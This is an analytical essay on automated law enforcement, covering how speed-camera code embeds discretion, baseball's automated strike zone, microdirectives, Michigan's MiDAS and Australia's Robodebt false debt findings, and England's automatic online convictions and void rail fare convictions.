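An invented example shows where the differences come from. On a road with a 50 mph limit, a sensor records a car's speed every ten seconds, giving twelve readings: 49, 52, 53, 51, 50, 54, 58, 61, 57, 50, 51 and 49. The driver drifts over the limit going downhill, accelerates to pass a lorry, and later drifts over again.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
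|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 | 8 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 50 | 3 |
| Every run above 50 that lasts at least three readings | 2 |
| Every run above 55 | 1 |
| Every run above 55 that lasts at least four readings | 0 |

All five programs enforce a 50 mph limit, and a law that simply prohibits driving faster than 50 mph gives no basis for choosing among them. The number of tickets also depends on the sensor. If it took a reading every second, the first program would issue about 80 tickets for the same driving.

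The second program, which looks the most natural, can oddly issue more tickets to a driver who slows down. The driver slowed to 50 after the hill, which ended one offence and allowed another to begin. Had she stayed at 51, she would have received two tickets instead of three.

Legislators never had to settle these questions because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes one ticket or none. When enforcement is automated, whoever writes the program has to answer them. Discretion therefore moves from an officer, who decides about one driver after hearing what she has to say, to a programmer, who decides about every driver in advance, including drivers in situations the programmer never imagined.

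The program at least treats all drivers who drive the same way equally, but a programmer has no authority to decide how strict the law should be. According to Robohub, the experimenters warned governments against leaving the coding to outside companies, because someone with the power to make rules should decide even seemingly minor details. They also wanted a standards body for such systems and code that anyone could examine. Harry Surden, who chaired their session, pointed out that something similar had already happened in tax. TurboTax contains many judgements about what the law means, and the American tax authority has accepted them more or less without question.

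A detailed specification from a legislature or ministry would solve much of this problem. It could set the tolerance and the minimum duration of an offence, and define when one offence ends and the next begins. Officials would then exercise the discretion in public, and voters could object to the result.

### Baseball's automated strike zone

Major League Baseball has probably worked harder on such a specification than any government. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) interviewed league executives and fans, attended games and examined historical documents to study the league's seven-year effort to automate one rule.

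When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a "ball", which counts against the pitcher. The rulebook defines the zone precisely, and high-speed cameras can track the pitch to within a fraction of an inch, but the league's Automated Ball-Strike System deliberately enforces a different zone.

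| | Rulebook | Automated system | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batter's stance | 53.5% of standing height | Cameras could not measure the stance reliably |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | 27% of standing height | The same |
| Shape | A box over the whole plate | A flat plane at the middle of the plate | Umpires rarely call certain curveballs strikes |

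Curveballs are the clearest case of the league choosing not to follow its own rule. A curveball drops sharply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip the edge of the box and count as a strike under the rulebook, but umpires normally call that pitch a ball. When the league tested the full box in 2019, players complained, and umpires later warned that nobody would believe the system if it called such pitches strikes. The league flattened the zone and moved it back until the system's calls matched the umpires'.

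The league chose the exact percentages for commercial reasons. Fans wanted more action, so it tried several settings and watched how often batters struck out or walked to first base without hitting the ball. No principle of fairness requires the top of the zone to be at 53.5% of a batter's height.

The league also gave up automating every call. In its 2024 survey, only 8% of players and coaches wanted full automation, while 54% preferred a system of challenges and 38% preferred umpires alone. Full automation was more popular with fans, at 23%, but more fans wanted umpires alone. In the version adopted for the 2026 season, a human umpire calls each pitch and a team can appeal to the machine until it has lost two challenges. Tests in the top minor league in 2024 averaged 3.9 challenges a game, about 1% of pitches. This reverses the usual order of human review, since the person decides first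 and the machine makes the final decision on any challenged pitch.

A strike zone doesn't affect anyone's liberty, and the league could change its policy whenever players disliked a result, whereas drivers have no such influence over speed cameras. But the league had a precise rule, excellent sensors and seven years to work on it, and still chose not to enforce the rule to the letter, so governments should expect the same difficulty with speed limits. Wang and colleagues note that many speed cameras already trigger fines only when drivers are several miles an hour over the limit, partly because the cameras are imperfect and partly because people would not accept anything stricter.

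They conclude that enforcement technology is best understood as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it. That describes how players and drivers experience these systems, but a court could not adopt that view. Drivers wronged by England's lagging cameras could be cleared only because the law was distinct from what the cameras enforced.

### The argument against perfect enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues argue that a government should not try to punish every breach, even if it had a faultless specification and perfect sensors. They trace the leniency that legislators relied on largely to the time and money it took to detect, investigate and punish an offence. Most offences went unpunished as a result, and machines remove that limit on enforcement.

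The effect of a penalty depends on that limit too. If the police catch one speeding driver in 50 and the fine is £100, speeding costs a driver £2 a time on average. With a camera that catches everyone, it costs £100. Few legislators do this sum explicitly, but they often set heavy fines for offences that are hard to detect, hoping to deter people who will probably get away with it. A legislature could restore the old average penalty by cutting the fine to £2, so to that extent the objection is to automating old laws without revising them.

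Two of the article's other arguments would still hold after such a revision. One is that programmers cannot anticipate every situation. A self-driving car might slide through a stop sign on snow and record that it had stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning. A driver speeding with a sick child in the back seat may have a legal defence of necessity, which a speed sensor cannot take into account.

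The other is that societies sometimes improve because people break the law. Hartzog and colleagues cite Gandhi and Martin Luther King. These examples are a stronger argument against machines that prevent offences than against machines that detect them. King broke laws openly and went to jail for it, so better detection would have made little difference to him, but a system that made the offence impossible would have stopped him from protesting this way. Hartzog seems to have recognised this, since Robohub reports that he called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

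The article recommends preserving inefficiency in law enforcement. It divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposes that a government that automates one of these should keep or add human involvement in another. For example, people should review the evidence if cameras find the offences, and hear the appeals if a machine issues the penalties. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva checked every case from the city's red-light cameras, about 40 each morning, and rejected around 20% of them, close to the 17% that Queensland's state reviewers rejected. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer witnessed the offence and issued the ticket in person.

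"Inefficiency" means two things here. Silva looked at each photograph and dismissed the doubtful ones, so he had a reason for letting those drivers off. A driver who speeds past a lay-by where a police car sometimes parks, but which happens to be empty, escapes only by luck. The first kind of inefficiency is easy to defend. The second protects people against oppressive laws and overzealous governments, but it does so at random and protects dangerous drivers too.

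Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014) points out that a government could program its cameras to ticket only one speeding driver in four, but it would then have to explain itself to the family of someone killed by a driver whom the cameras had caught and ignored. People tend to blame the driver when an overstretched police force misses a speeder, but a decision to ignore known offences is harder to excuse, even if the same number of drivers go free.

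### Prejudice and the reform of bad laws

Discretion also allows prejudice. Officers who can choose which drivers to let off may show the leniency that Hartzog and colleagues value mostly to people who resemble them. The researchers acknowledge this and quote Elizabeth Joh, the law professor whom Danaher also cited, on the harm that biased traffic stops do to whole communities. Officers often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of something else, and Joh argued that they would lose that pretext if cameras took over traffic enforcement.

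Researchers measured racial bias in Florida's speeding enforcement by using location data from the ride-hailing company Lyft to find out how fast its drivers drove. White and minority drivers showed no discernible difference in speeding. But at identical speeds, minority drivers were 33% more likely to get a ticket and their fines were 34% higher, according to the summary that marojejian (2025) posted with *Location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, a link to the research in the journal *Science*. The study covers one company's drivers in one state, but it avoids the usual weakness of such research, which is the lack of data on how drivers who were not stopped had behaved.

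A camera that applied one threshold to everyone would remove this bias, as long as the police did not cluster the cameras in minority neighbourhoods. A government can give all drivers the same 5 mph tolerance, whatever their race, which keeps much of the leniency and removes the prejudice. But it can't write leniency into the code for situations that nobody foresaw. In those situations, a driver needs a person who will listen to her, and some of the prejudice may return with that person.

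Supporters of full enforcement can also argue that it would improve the law. A foolish law can stay in force for decades if the police ignore it or use it only against people they dislike. If a machine fined everyone who broke it, including legislators and their friends, the legislators would soon repeal it.

This is plausible for an offence as common as speeding, but the public may oppose the automated enforcement rather than the law. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras. 59% of voters supported banning the cameras, but running a red light remained illegal. Pressure for change would be even weaker for laws that affect small or unpopular groups, because most voters would never receive a fine. Christina Mulligan, a legal scholar whom Günther (2026) quotes in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, thinks that perfect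 enforcement would make it harder for a society to build momentum against unjust laws. Her view seems safer for laws that affect minorities, though the supporters have a better case when a law affects nearly everyone.

### Microdirectives

Most objections to perfect enforcement assume that the law is too crude to fit every situation it covers. A 50 mph limit is too strict for an expert driver on an empty road and too lenient for a novice in fog, so someone has to make allowances. In 2017 the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that this would change as data replaced both rules and standards with microdirectives, the automated personal instructions that Devins and colleagues argued against.

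A legislature would set only a goal, such as safe and smooth traffic. A system would combine that goal with data about the driver, the road and the weather, calculate what this driver should do now, and send her an instruction, called a microdirective, before she acts. Casey and Niblett's example is a limit of 51.2 mph for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The driver gets the certainty of a rule, but one fitted to her circumstances as closely as a standard such as "drive with due care" would be. She no longer has to work out what due care requires, and no court has to judge afterwards whether she got it right. Language models can also attempt to apply a standard to particular facts, but a microdirective determines in advance what the standard requires.

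Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat have extended the idea to much of the law. In their model, as Günther describes it, courts would judge negligence according to the abilities of the person who caused the harm, and the right to return goods would vary with the buyer. Criminal penalties would vary with the offender, each set to outweigh what that person hoped to gain.

The precision of 51.2 is misleading because the goal behind it contains a conflict between saving time and saving lives, since faster traffic kills more people. Someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a death, and more data about the driver won't settle that. The programmers in the 2013 experiment faced simple versions of this problem, and their different answers were visible in the number of tickets. The choice would be much harder to find in a system that issued millions of personal limits.

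Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, doubt that an accused person could defend herself against such a system. They point to breathalysers, which are far simpler. US courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet defendants have struggled to get access to the code, and the few who succeeded usually needed years of expensive litigation. Microdirectives would also make the law grow without limit, since every situation would produce a new authoritative instruction. A court could hardly check whether the system treated people equally if no two people had received the same instruction.

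They also object to the constant surveillance needed to tailor instructions to each person's circumstances. Penney's research found that personal legal threats from an authority make people less willing to speak and act freely. Penney and Schneier would allow automated personal instructions only in harmless areas of administration, and they want laws requiring that people can understand how the systems work. Their article is a warning about a possible future, so it offers little evidence about microdirectives, but the breathalyser cases show that their concern about access to evidence is serious.

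Günther, a German legal theorist, gives two further warnings, the first about what citizens know about each other. A speed limit on a sign applies to everyone who passes it, so drivers can compare their treatment and complain together if the limit is absurd. If each driver has a private limit, only the state knows what limits the others were given. He expects solidarity among citizens to break down, because nobody could put herself in another person's position. A private limit would also leave no public sign to film, and the English camera fault came to light because a dashcam had filmed one.

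His second warning is that people who only follow instructions will lose the ability to judge for themselves, and so to criticise the law. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to make the laws as well as obey them, and he thinks a person whom the system treats as a stream of data can hardly do either. This warning is harder to assess. Drivers who follow satellite navigation may get worse at finding their way, but that does not mean they get worse at deciding where to go.

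Günther treats microdirectives as a matter of degree. He accepts that it would be hard to object to a chip that slows a car to the speed limit, or one that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. Both devices could enforce a single public limit on everyone, in which case his first warning would not apply.

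## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

An agency that uses a computer to detect cheating on benefit claims has to rely on records that employers and tax offices keep for other purposes. Michigan tried this with unemployment benefits from 2013 to 2015, and Australia with social security payments from 2015 to 2019. In both places, the computer's finding could become a debt before any official had looked at the case.

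These schemes bear on the claim that machines can take over law enforcement because, in each case, the government decided that a particular person had done something wrong or owed it money, set the amount and collected it. Together they made such findings against about 480,000 people. Both schemes were run by benefit agencies rather than police forces, and the findings were not criminal convictions.

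### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS searched for mismatches between what claimants told the agency and what employers reported. A mismatch can mean that a claimant hid a job, but it can also mean that an employer mistyped a date or paid someone in March for work she did in February.

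According to the claimants' allegations, as a federal appeals court summarised them in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS next posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave her ten days to answer. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the account. If the claimant did not answer, or her answer met preset criteria, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), which reports the settlement of another federal lawsuit, acknowledges the agency's former practice of "using a computer to identify cases of fraud and assess ...".

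Fraud, unlike a mistake, requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of it. Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at 400% of the overpayment, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so a claimant accused of taking $1,800 too much would owe $9,000 in all. Northern Express reported that Theresa Martin got a bill for almost that much after claiming benefits in 2013 and later cleared her name. The state collected such debts by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages (taking money from people's pay before they receive it), according to Michigan Public's *Judge poised to approve Michigan unemployment glitch settlement* (2023).

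A state lawyer told a court that the agency had also used MiDAS to reassess old claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

### The error rate

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and published a review of 22,427 of them in late 2016. It found that 20,965 of the cases, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

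That commonly quoted figure covers only the first batch. The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). If the total includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 80% of the rest.

A reversal means that the agency could not support a finding of fraud, for example because it had not overpaid the claimant at all. The claimant may still have made mistakes on her forms. Many of those accused lost no money. The State of Michigan's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that the agency owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases, and said that in many cases it had never collected any of the penalty. Even so, the state had wrongly recorded more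 than 50,000 findings of fraud.

A software fault partly explains the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press report, describes records that point to a major problem with importing data into the $47 million system. MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. An employee who opened a file with half the papers missing would probably have looked for them.

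Michigan sent out penalties based on incorrect flags. Queensland's phone and seat belt cameras had a similar share of incorrect flags, but that system worked tolerably well because reviewers threw them out before any driver heard about them.

### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's scheme, now known as Robodebt, used income averaging to check the earnings that benefit recipients reported. A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what her employer had paid her over the whole year. The Department of Human Services divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what she had declared.

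Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing and claims benefits for the second half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
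| Averaged income (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit recalculated from the average | None | A$75 |

She declared her income truthfully and received exactly what the law gave her. But averaging makes it look as if she had a job all along and concealed it:

false debt = fortnights on benefits × (benefit correctly paid − benefit recalculated from the average)

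This comes to 13 × (A$500 − A$75), or A$5,525. The department could add a penalty of 10%, which brings the bill to A$6,077.50.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. It fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the scheme wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

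People could correct the figures online, but an honest answer could lead to a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Commission's overview, which describes how the letter showed the recipient her employer's name and her earnings for the period and asked her to confirm them. If the total was right, she might well confirm it. The system then averaged that total and raised a debt without any warning to her that it would do so.

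By 27 January 2017, four months after the full online launch, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the final figures at A$1.763 billion or more in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It has conceded that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis.

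### The burden of proof

An agency that accuses someone of owing money would normally have to show that the debt exists. Australian officials more or less did this before Robodebt. When a recipient's details did not match the tax records, a compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide pay details.

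Robodebt left that work to recipients. They had to find out what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Their employers might have gone out of business or might refuse to help, and recipients lacked the department's legal power to demand the records.

The department also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients got in touch. Some of the others had moved house or no longer checked their government inbox, and some did not understand what they had to do. Those people got debts by default, so the department could raise as much money from a letter sent to an old address as from proof of an overpayment. It therefore had little financial reason to make sure that its letters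 arrived. MiDAS created the same incentive in Michigan by treating unanswered questionnaires as admissions.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, described the general problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), before either scheme existed. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed general rule and let the public comment on it. When they apply a rule to an individual, they have to tell her what they are accusing her of and give her a chance to answer, which lawyers call due process. Citron argued that an automated system makes rules and decides cases at the same time, without the safeguards required for either. In her account, programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, the public never sees the altered rule, and the people it affects receive notices that explain too little for them to respond properly.

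Income averaging fits her account closely. The statute referred to the income a person actually received in a fortnight, but the program used an average, a change Parliament had never voted for. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a recipient who was sure the figure was wrong could not identify the error.

Citron also explained why individual appeals would not solve this. Courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Finding a fault in a program is expensive, and the claimant may be disputing only a few thousand dollars. A court that looks at one claim at a time will therefore undervalue a full investigation, because the same fault may have affected everyone else whose case went through the program. Citron wanted systems to record which rules produced each decision, agencies to test their code, and hearing officers to explain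 any reliance on the computer's output.

Her proposals resemble those of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which recommended a clear route for people to seek review, plain-language explanations of how a system works, and publication of its rules so that independent experts could examine them. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms made or considered since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

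### Who noticed and who could stop it

A driver's dashcam exposed the fault in England's speed cameras, but in Australia the government's own lawyers, at the Department of Social Services, warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

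By the start of 2017, newspapers had reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain the effects of income averaging. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, rejected the method in numerous cases. But each ruling covered only the debt of the person who had appealed, so the department could accept it and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings, which suggests that other recipients had little chance of hearing about them.

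The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme. The Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, and handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. Most of the usual checks existed, and several produced the right answer, but only ministers, senior officials or a court could stop the whole scheme. The ministers chose to defend it, and it continued until November 2019.

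Michigan's agency could also have seen from its own figures that something was wrong, because most people who appealed against a fraud finding won. A state audit found that only 8% of appealed findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditors also found that the agency had not given people proper notice, so they missed the deadline to appeal.

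Correction took far longer than the schemes themselves.

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings began | October 2013 | About July 2015 |
| They stopped | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| People affected | 49,910 | About 433,000 |
| Court approved a settlement | January 2024 | June 2021, and a larger one in June 2026 |
| Amount | US$20 million for about 3,000 people | A$112 million, then A$475 million for about 125,000 people |

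The Michigan settlement ended *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that claimants began in 2015. The state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages (Michigan Public, 2022). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that class members will get back more than the agency took from them, but they make up only about 6% of the people in the state's review. Most of the others had lost no money to the agency or fell outside the dates that the settlement covers. The agency had separately refunded US$20.8 million.

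Australia cancelled the averaged debts in 2020, and Scott Morrison, the prime minister, apologised. He had approved the original proposal as a minister in 2015. The first class action settlement followed in 2021. The Royal Commission then obtained a huge number of government documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These allowed the claimants to allege that five senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that she was acting unlawfully, or not to have cared whether she was. The government settled before any court ruled on the allegation, and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including the costs of running the settlement.

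Under the new settlement, people from whom the government collected an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a payment of up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Justice Beach said there were many documented deaths connected to the debts. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the administrator should start paying before the end of 2026. The court expects the last individual payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

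Identifiable people created Robodebt, and investigators eventually named them, so Danaher's responsibility gap, in which nobody can say who is to blame, doesn't describe the scheme very well. The claimants lacked the documents, though, and getting them took a Royal Commission with the power to demand them, which few people accused by an automated system can expect.

The scheme also lost money instead of saving it. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes a lot of money the government was never entitled to. Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the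 Royal Commission's estimate of a net cost of A$565 million, which is a fairer measure of the loss up to 2023 but leaves out the second settlement.

### Bad rules or bad automation

Supporters of automation can reply that people caused both disasters. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who said that the machine had not failed and blamed people for misjudging what it could do. Averaging incomes would have broken the same law if a civil servant had done it by hand.

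Good evidence supports this reply. Australia ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. Michigan shows that a state that wants to pay fewer benefits can do so without a computer. Its legislators set the 400% penalty and had restricted eligibility for benefits two years before MiDAS arrived. The share of unemployed people who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that this low rate "was baked into the system".

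But removing the staff meant that a bad rule could affect many more people in a short time. Australian compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. Examining the 866,857 mismatches in the original plan would have taken about 43 years at the old rate, while at the new rate the notices could in principle go out in about 43 weeks. The Royal Commission found that the savings depended on reducing human involvement, and preferably removing it. Ministers could hardly have approved the scheme on those terms if they had needed to hire enough officers to run it.

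Greater scale also made each accusation less reliable. The officers had picked the 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the Commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the money. Real debts were less common among the remaining hundreds of thousands of files. Averaging was an unsound method, but even a sound one would have produced a larger share of false positives among them.

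Speed mattered because a recipient needs time to receive a letter, work out what is wrong and find someone who will listen. When officers handle 400 cases a week, the first complaints can arrive while the number of wrong debts is still small. A few weeks after the public outcry began, Robodebt had already raised nearly 100,000 debts based on averaged income.

The scheme also removed the person most likely to notice an absurd result. In the worked example, an officer who opened the file would have seen that the woman reported losing her job on the date her wages stopped, and could have settled the matter with one call to the employer. The program had no step for that call, and the remaining officers had instructions to send people back to the website.

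An officer can only prevent a wrong debt if she has the authority to act on what she notices. In the manual version of 2015, officers were told to apply the same method as the computer, so they added little. The Royal Commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it, which suggests that the department had not been listening. Staff would probably have prevented many individual errors, but they could not have made the policy lawful.

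The reply is therefore right about who deserves the blame, but it does not justify automating these decisions. A lawful version of Robodebt would have needed each person's actual pay for each fortnight, and collecting it from employers would have used up much of the saving. If employers routinely reported each fortnight's pay to the government, a program could apply the Australian rule without averaging. That would remove the worst error, but employers would still make mistakes in their reports, and somebody would have to check for them.

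Giving up on matching records would be costly too. Michigan's agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a later audit found more than $245 million in possibly improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Computers are well suited to comparing a list of claimants with a list of deaths. Economic Justice Australia, a legal organisation that gave evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry, said such matching should do no more than start an investigation by a compliance officer (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2022). Australia worked roughly this way before 2015, at the pace its officers could manage.

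## Conviction without a magistrate in England and Wales

In 2022 the UK Parliament approved automated convictions for England and Wales, but only where the accused person admits the offence and agrees to the penalty. Michigan's computer, by contrast, treated an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of fraud. If consent can justify removing judges from any criminal cases, it should justify removing them from these, because the first offences on the government's list were minor ones such as fishing without a licence.

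Ministers never brought conviction without a magistrate into use. Meanwhile, thousands of rail passengers were unlawfully convicted under the older procedure it was meant to relieve, in which a magistrate decides each case.

### How an online conviction would work

The *Judicial Review and Courts Act* (2022) created the automatic online conviction. The prosecutor serves a written charge on the accused, who also gets an electronic message explaining the option. If she accepts the option, she pleads guilty, agrees to the conviction and the penalty, and is automatically convicted. No magistrate reads the case, although the law treats the result as a conviction by a named magistrates' court.

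The option is open to adults and companies. An offence qualifies only if it is a summary offence (the least serious kind, which magistrates try without a jury), cannot lead to prison, and appears on a list that both Houses of Parliament have approved. The government planned to start with three offences. Its equalities statement, *Automatic Online Convictions and Penalties (AOCP)*, gives the penalties.

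| Offence | Fine | Surcharge (40% of the fine) | Maximum compensation | Most a person would pay, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail fare evasion | £66 | £26.40 | £10 | £102.40 |
| Tram fare evasion | £80 | £32 | £10 | £122 |
| Fishing without a rod licence | £123 | £49.20 | £10 | £182.20 |

The offender also pays the prosecution's costs, and the prosecutor decides the amount. The Act requires a maximum for compensation but not for costs, though the Ministry of Justice had earlier promised a standard amount, according to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*.

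The software can be simple, since it only has to look up a figure. The main change is in the sentencing law. A magistrate setting a fine applies something like a standard, weighing how serious the offence was and what the offender can afford, whereas the online procedure applies a rule with set fines. This is still an automated decision, because no official would have considered the particular offender. The ministry insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", which is right only in the narrow sense that ministers and Parliament would have fixed the sentence beforehand.

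A person who regrets accepting can withdraw during a short cooling-off period. After that, a magistrates' court can set the conviction aside if it appears unjust. A single magistrate can do this, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass the case to a larger bench, where the convicted person can attend and argue. The court can also replace an unjust penalty, and it can act without an application.

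These powers are generous, but they can be used only after the conviction and only if somebody notices a problem. The Act also treats any acceptance that purports to come from the accused as hers. If a flatmate opened the message and clicked to accept, the accused would have a criminal conviction until a court removed it.

### In force, with no offences to apply to

The government consulted on the idea in 2016. A bill with similar measures fell at the 2017 general election, according to JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure* (2022), and ministers revived many of those measures in the bill that became the 2022 Act. They brought the online conviction procedure into force on 7 November 2023 through *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023*.

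The procedure still needed a list of offences. Ministers put a draft before Parliament on 4 December 2023 and withdrew it on 23 January 2024, before either House had approved it. UK Parliament's *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), the official record of the draft's progress, lists the outcome as "Instrument cannot become law".

No replacement seems to have followed by late 2026. The procedure was still in the *Magistrates' Courts Act* (1980) in May 2026, but it apparently covers no offence and has never been used to convict anyone. Any judgement about how well it would work has to be based on its design and the procedure it grew out of.

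### One magistrate and a file

That older procedure, the single justice procedure, began in April 2015 at a London court, for cases brought by the Metropolitan Police, the vehicle licensing agency (DVLA) and Transport for London. A year later the government moved to open it to TV Licensing, the Environment Agency, train companies and local councils, according to *Revolutionising summary justice* (2017), an article by the courts service, HMCTS.

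The prosecutor sends a notice to the accused, who can plead guilty, ask for a hearing or do nothing. If the accused pleads guilty or doesn't reply, a single magistrate decides the case from the papers, in private, with help from a legal adviser. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, described the process this way in a written answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prosecutions* (2025). She also acknowledged that errors had occurred.

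The procedure handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year. Magistrates' courts finished 1,448,163 cases of all kinds in total in the year to September 2025, according to another minister in Parallel Parliament's *Magistrates' Courts* (2026). Transform Justice's *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021) concluded from experience of the procedure that few defendants would participate effectively in an online criminal court either. The charity had also complained that nobody outside government could see how many people replied to the postal charges in a related online system for motoring offences. Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021) records an MP raising this point in committee.

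Under the single justice procedure, someone who has moved house can be convicted without ever seeing the charge. The magistrate is supposed to check that the evidence proves the offence, but the accused has said nothing to challenge it. The automated online procedure is stricter about consent and could not convict that person, because it requires the accused to accept the conviction.

Even a person who replies may benefit little from having a human judge. Irish Legal News' *England* reported the case of a pensioner whom the DVLA prosecuted for having an uninsured car on 6 February 2026. She wrote to the court that she understood she had been fully insured since the previous April, but a magistrate convicted her. After the Press Association, a news agency, took up the case, the DVLA offered to review her documents and said it would try to have the conviction overturned if a registration error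 was the cause. The case shows how little human review may achieve when the reviewer has only a letter and a file and makes no phone call, though it can't establish how often magistrates get it wrong, because journalists look for cases like this.

### The void railway convictions

In 2024 a court declared thousands of fare evasion convictions void, meaning that in law they had never happened. The commonly quoted number is about 74,000. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), the minister who opened a consultation on private prosecutions in March 2025 said only "thousands".

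The single justice procedure is only for offences that cannot lead to prison. Train companies could use it against passengers who broke the railway byelaws by travelling without a ticket, but several had also used it for prosecutions under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which allows a prison sentence. Although many of those passengers had presumably dodged their fares, the courts had no power to convict them in this way.

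Every case had formally gone to a magistrate with a legal adviser. Unlike the police officers who checked England's speed camera records, they could have found the error from the charge alone, because it named the Act. For years, either nobody asked whether the procedure covered that Act or nobody acted on the answer.

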